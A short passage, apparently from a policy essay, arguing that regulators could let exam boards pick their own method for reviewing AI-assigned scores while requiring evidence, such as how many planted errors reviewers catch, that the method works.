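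These are good reasons not to make every exam board use the same screen or send the same share of answers to people, but they don't justify excusing boards and schools from showing that their chosen method works. A regulator could let them choose the method and still ask what share of deliberately planted errors their reviewers caught and how many scores were tested. English exam boards already plant answers with known marks to monitor their examiners, so they have much of what they would need to test reviewers of AI scores.
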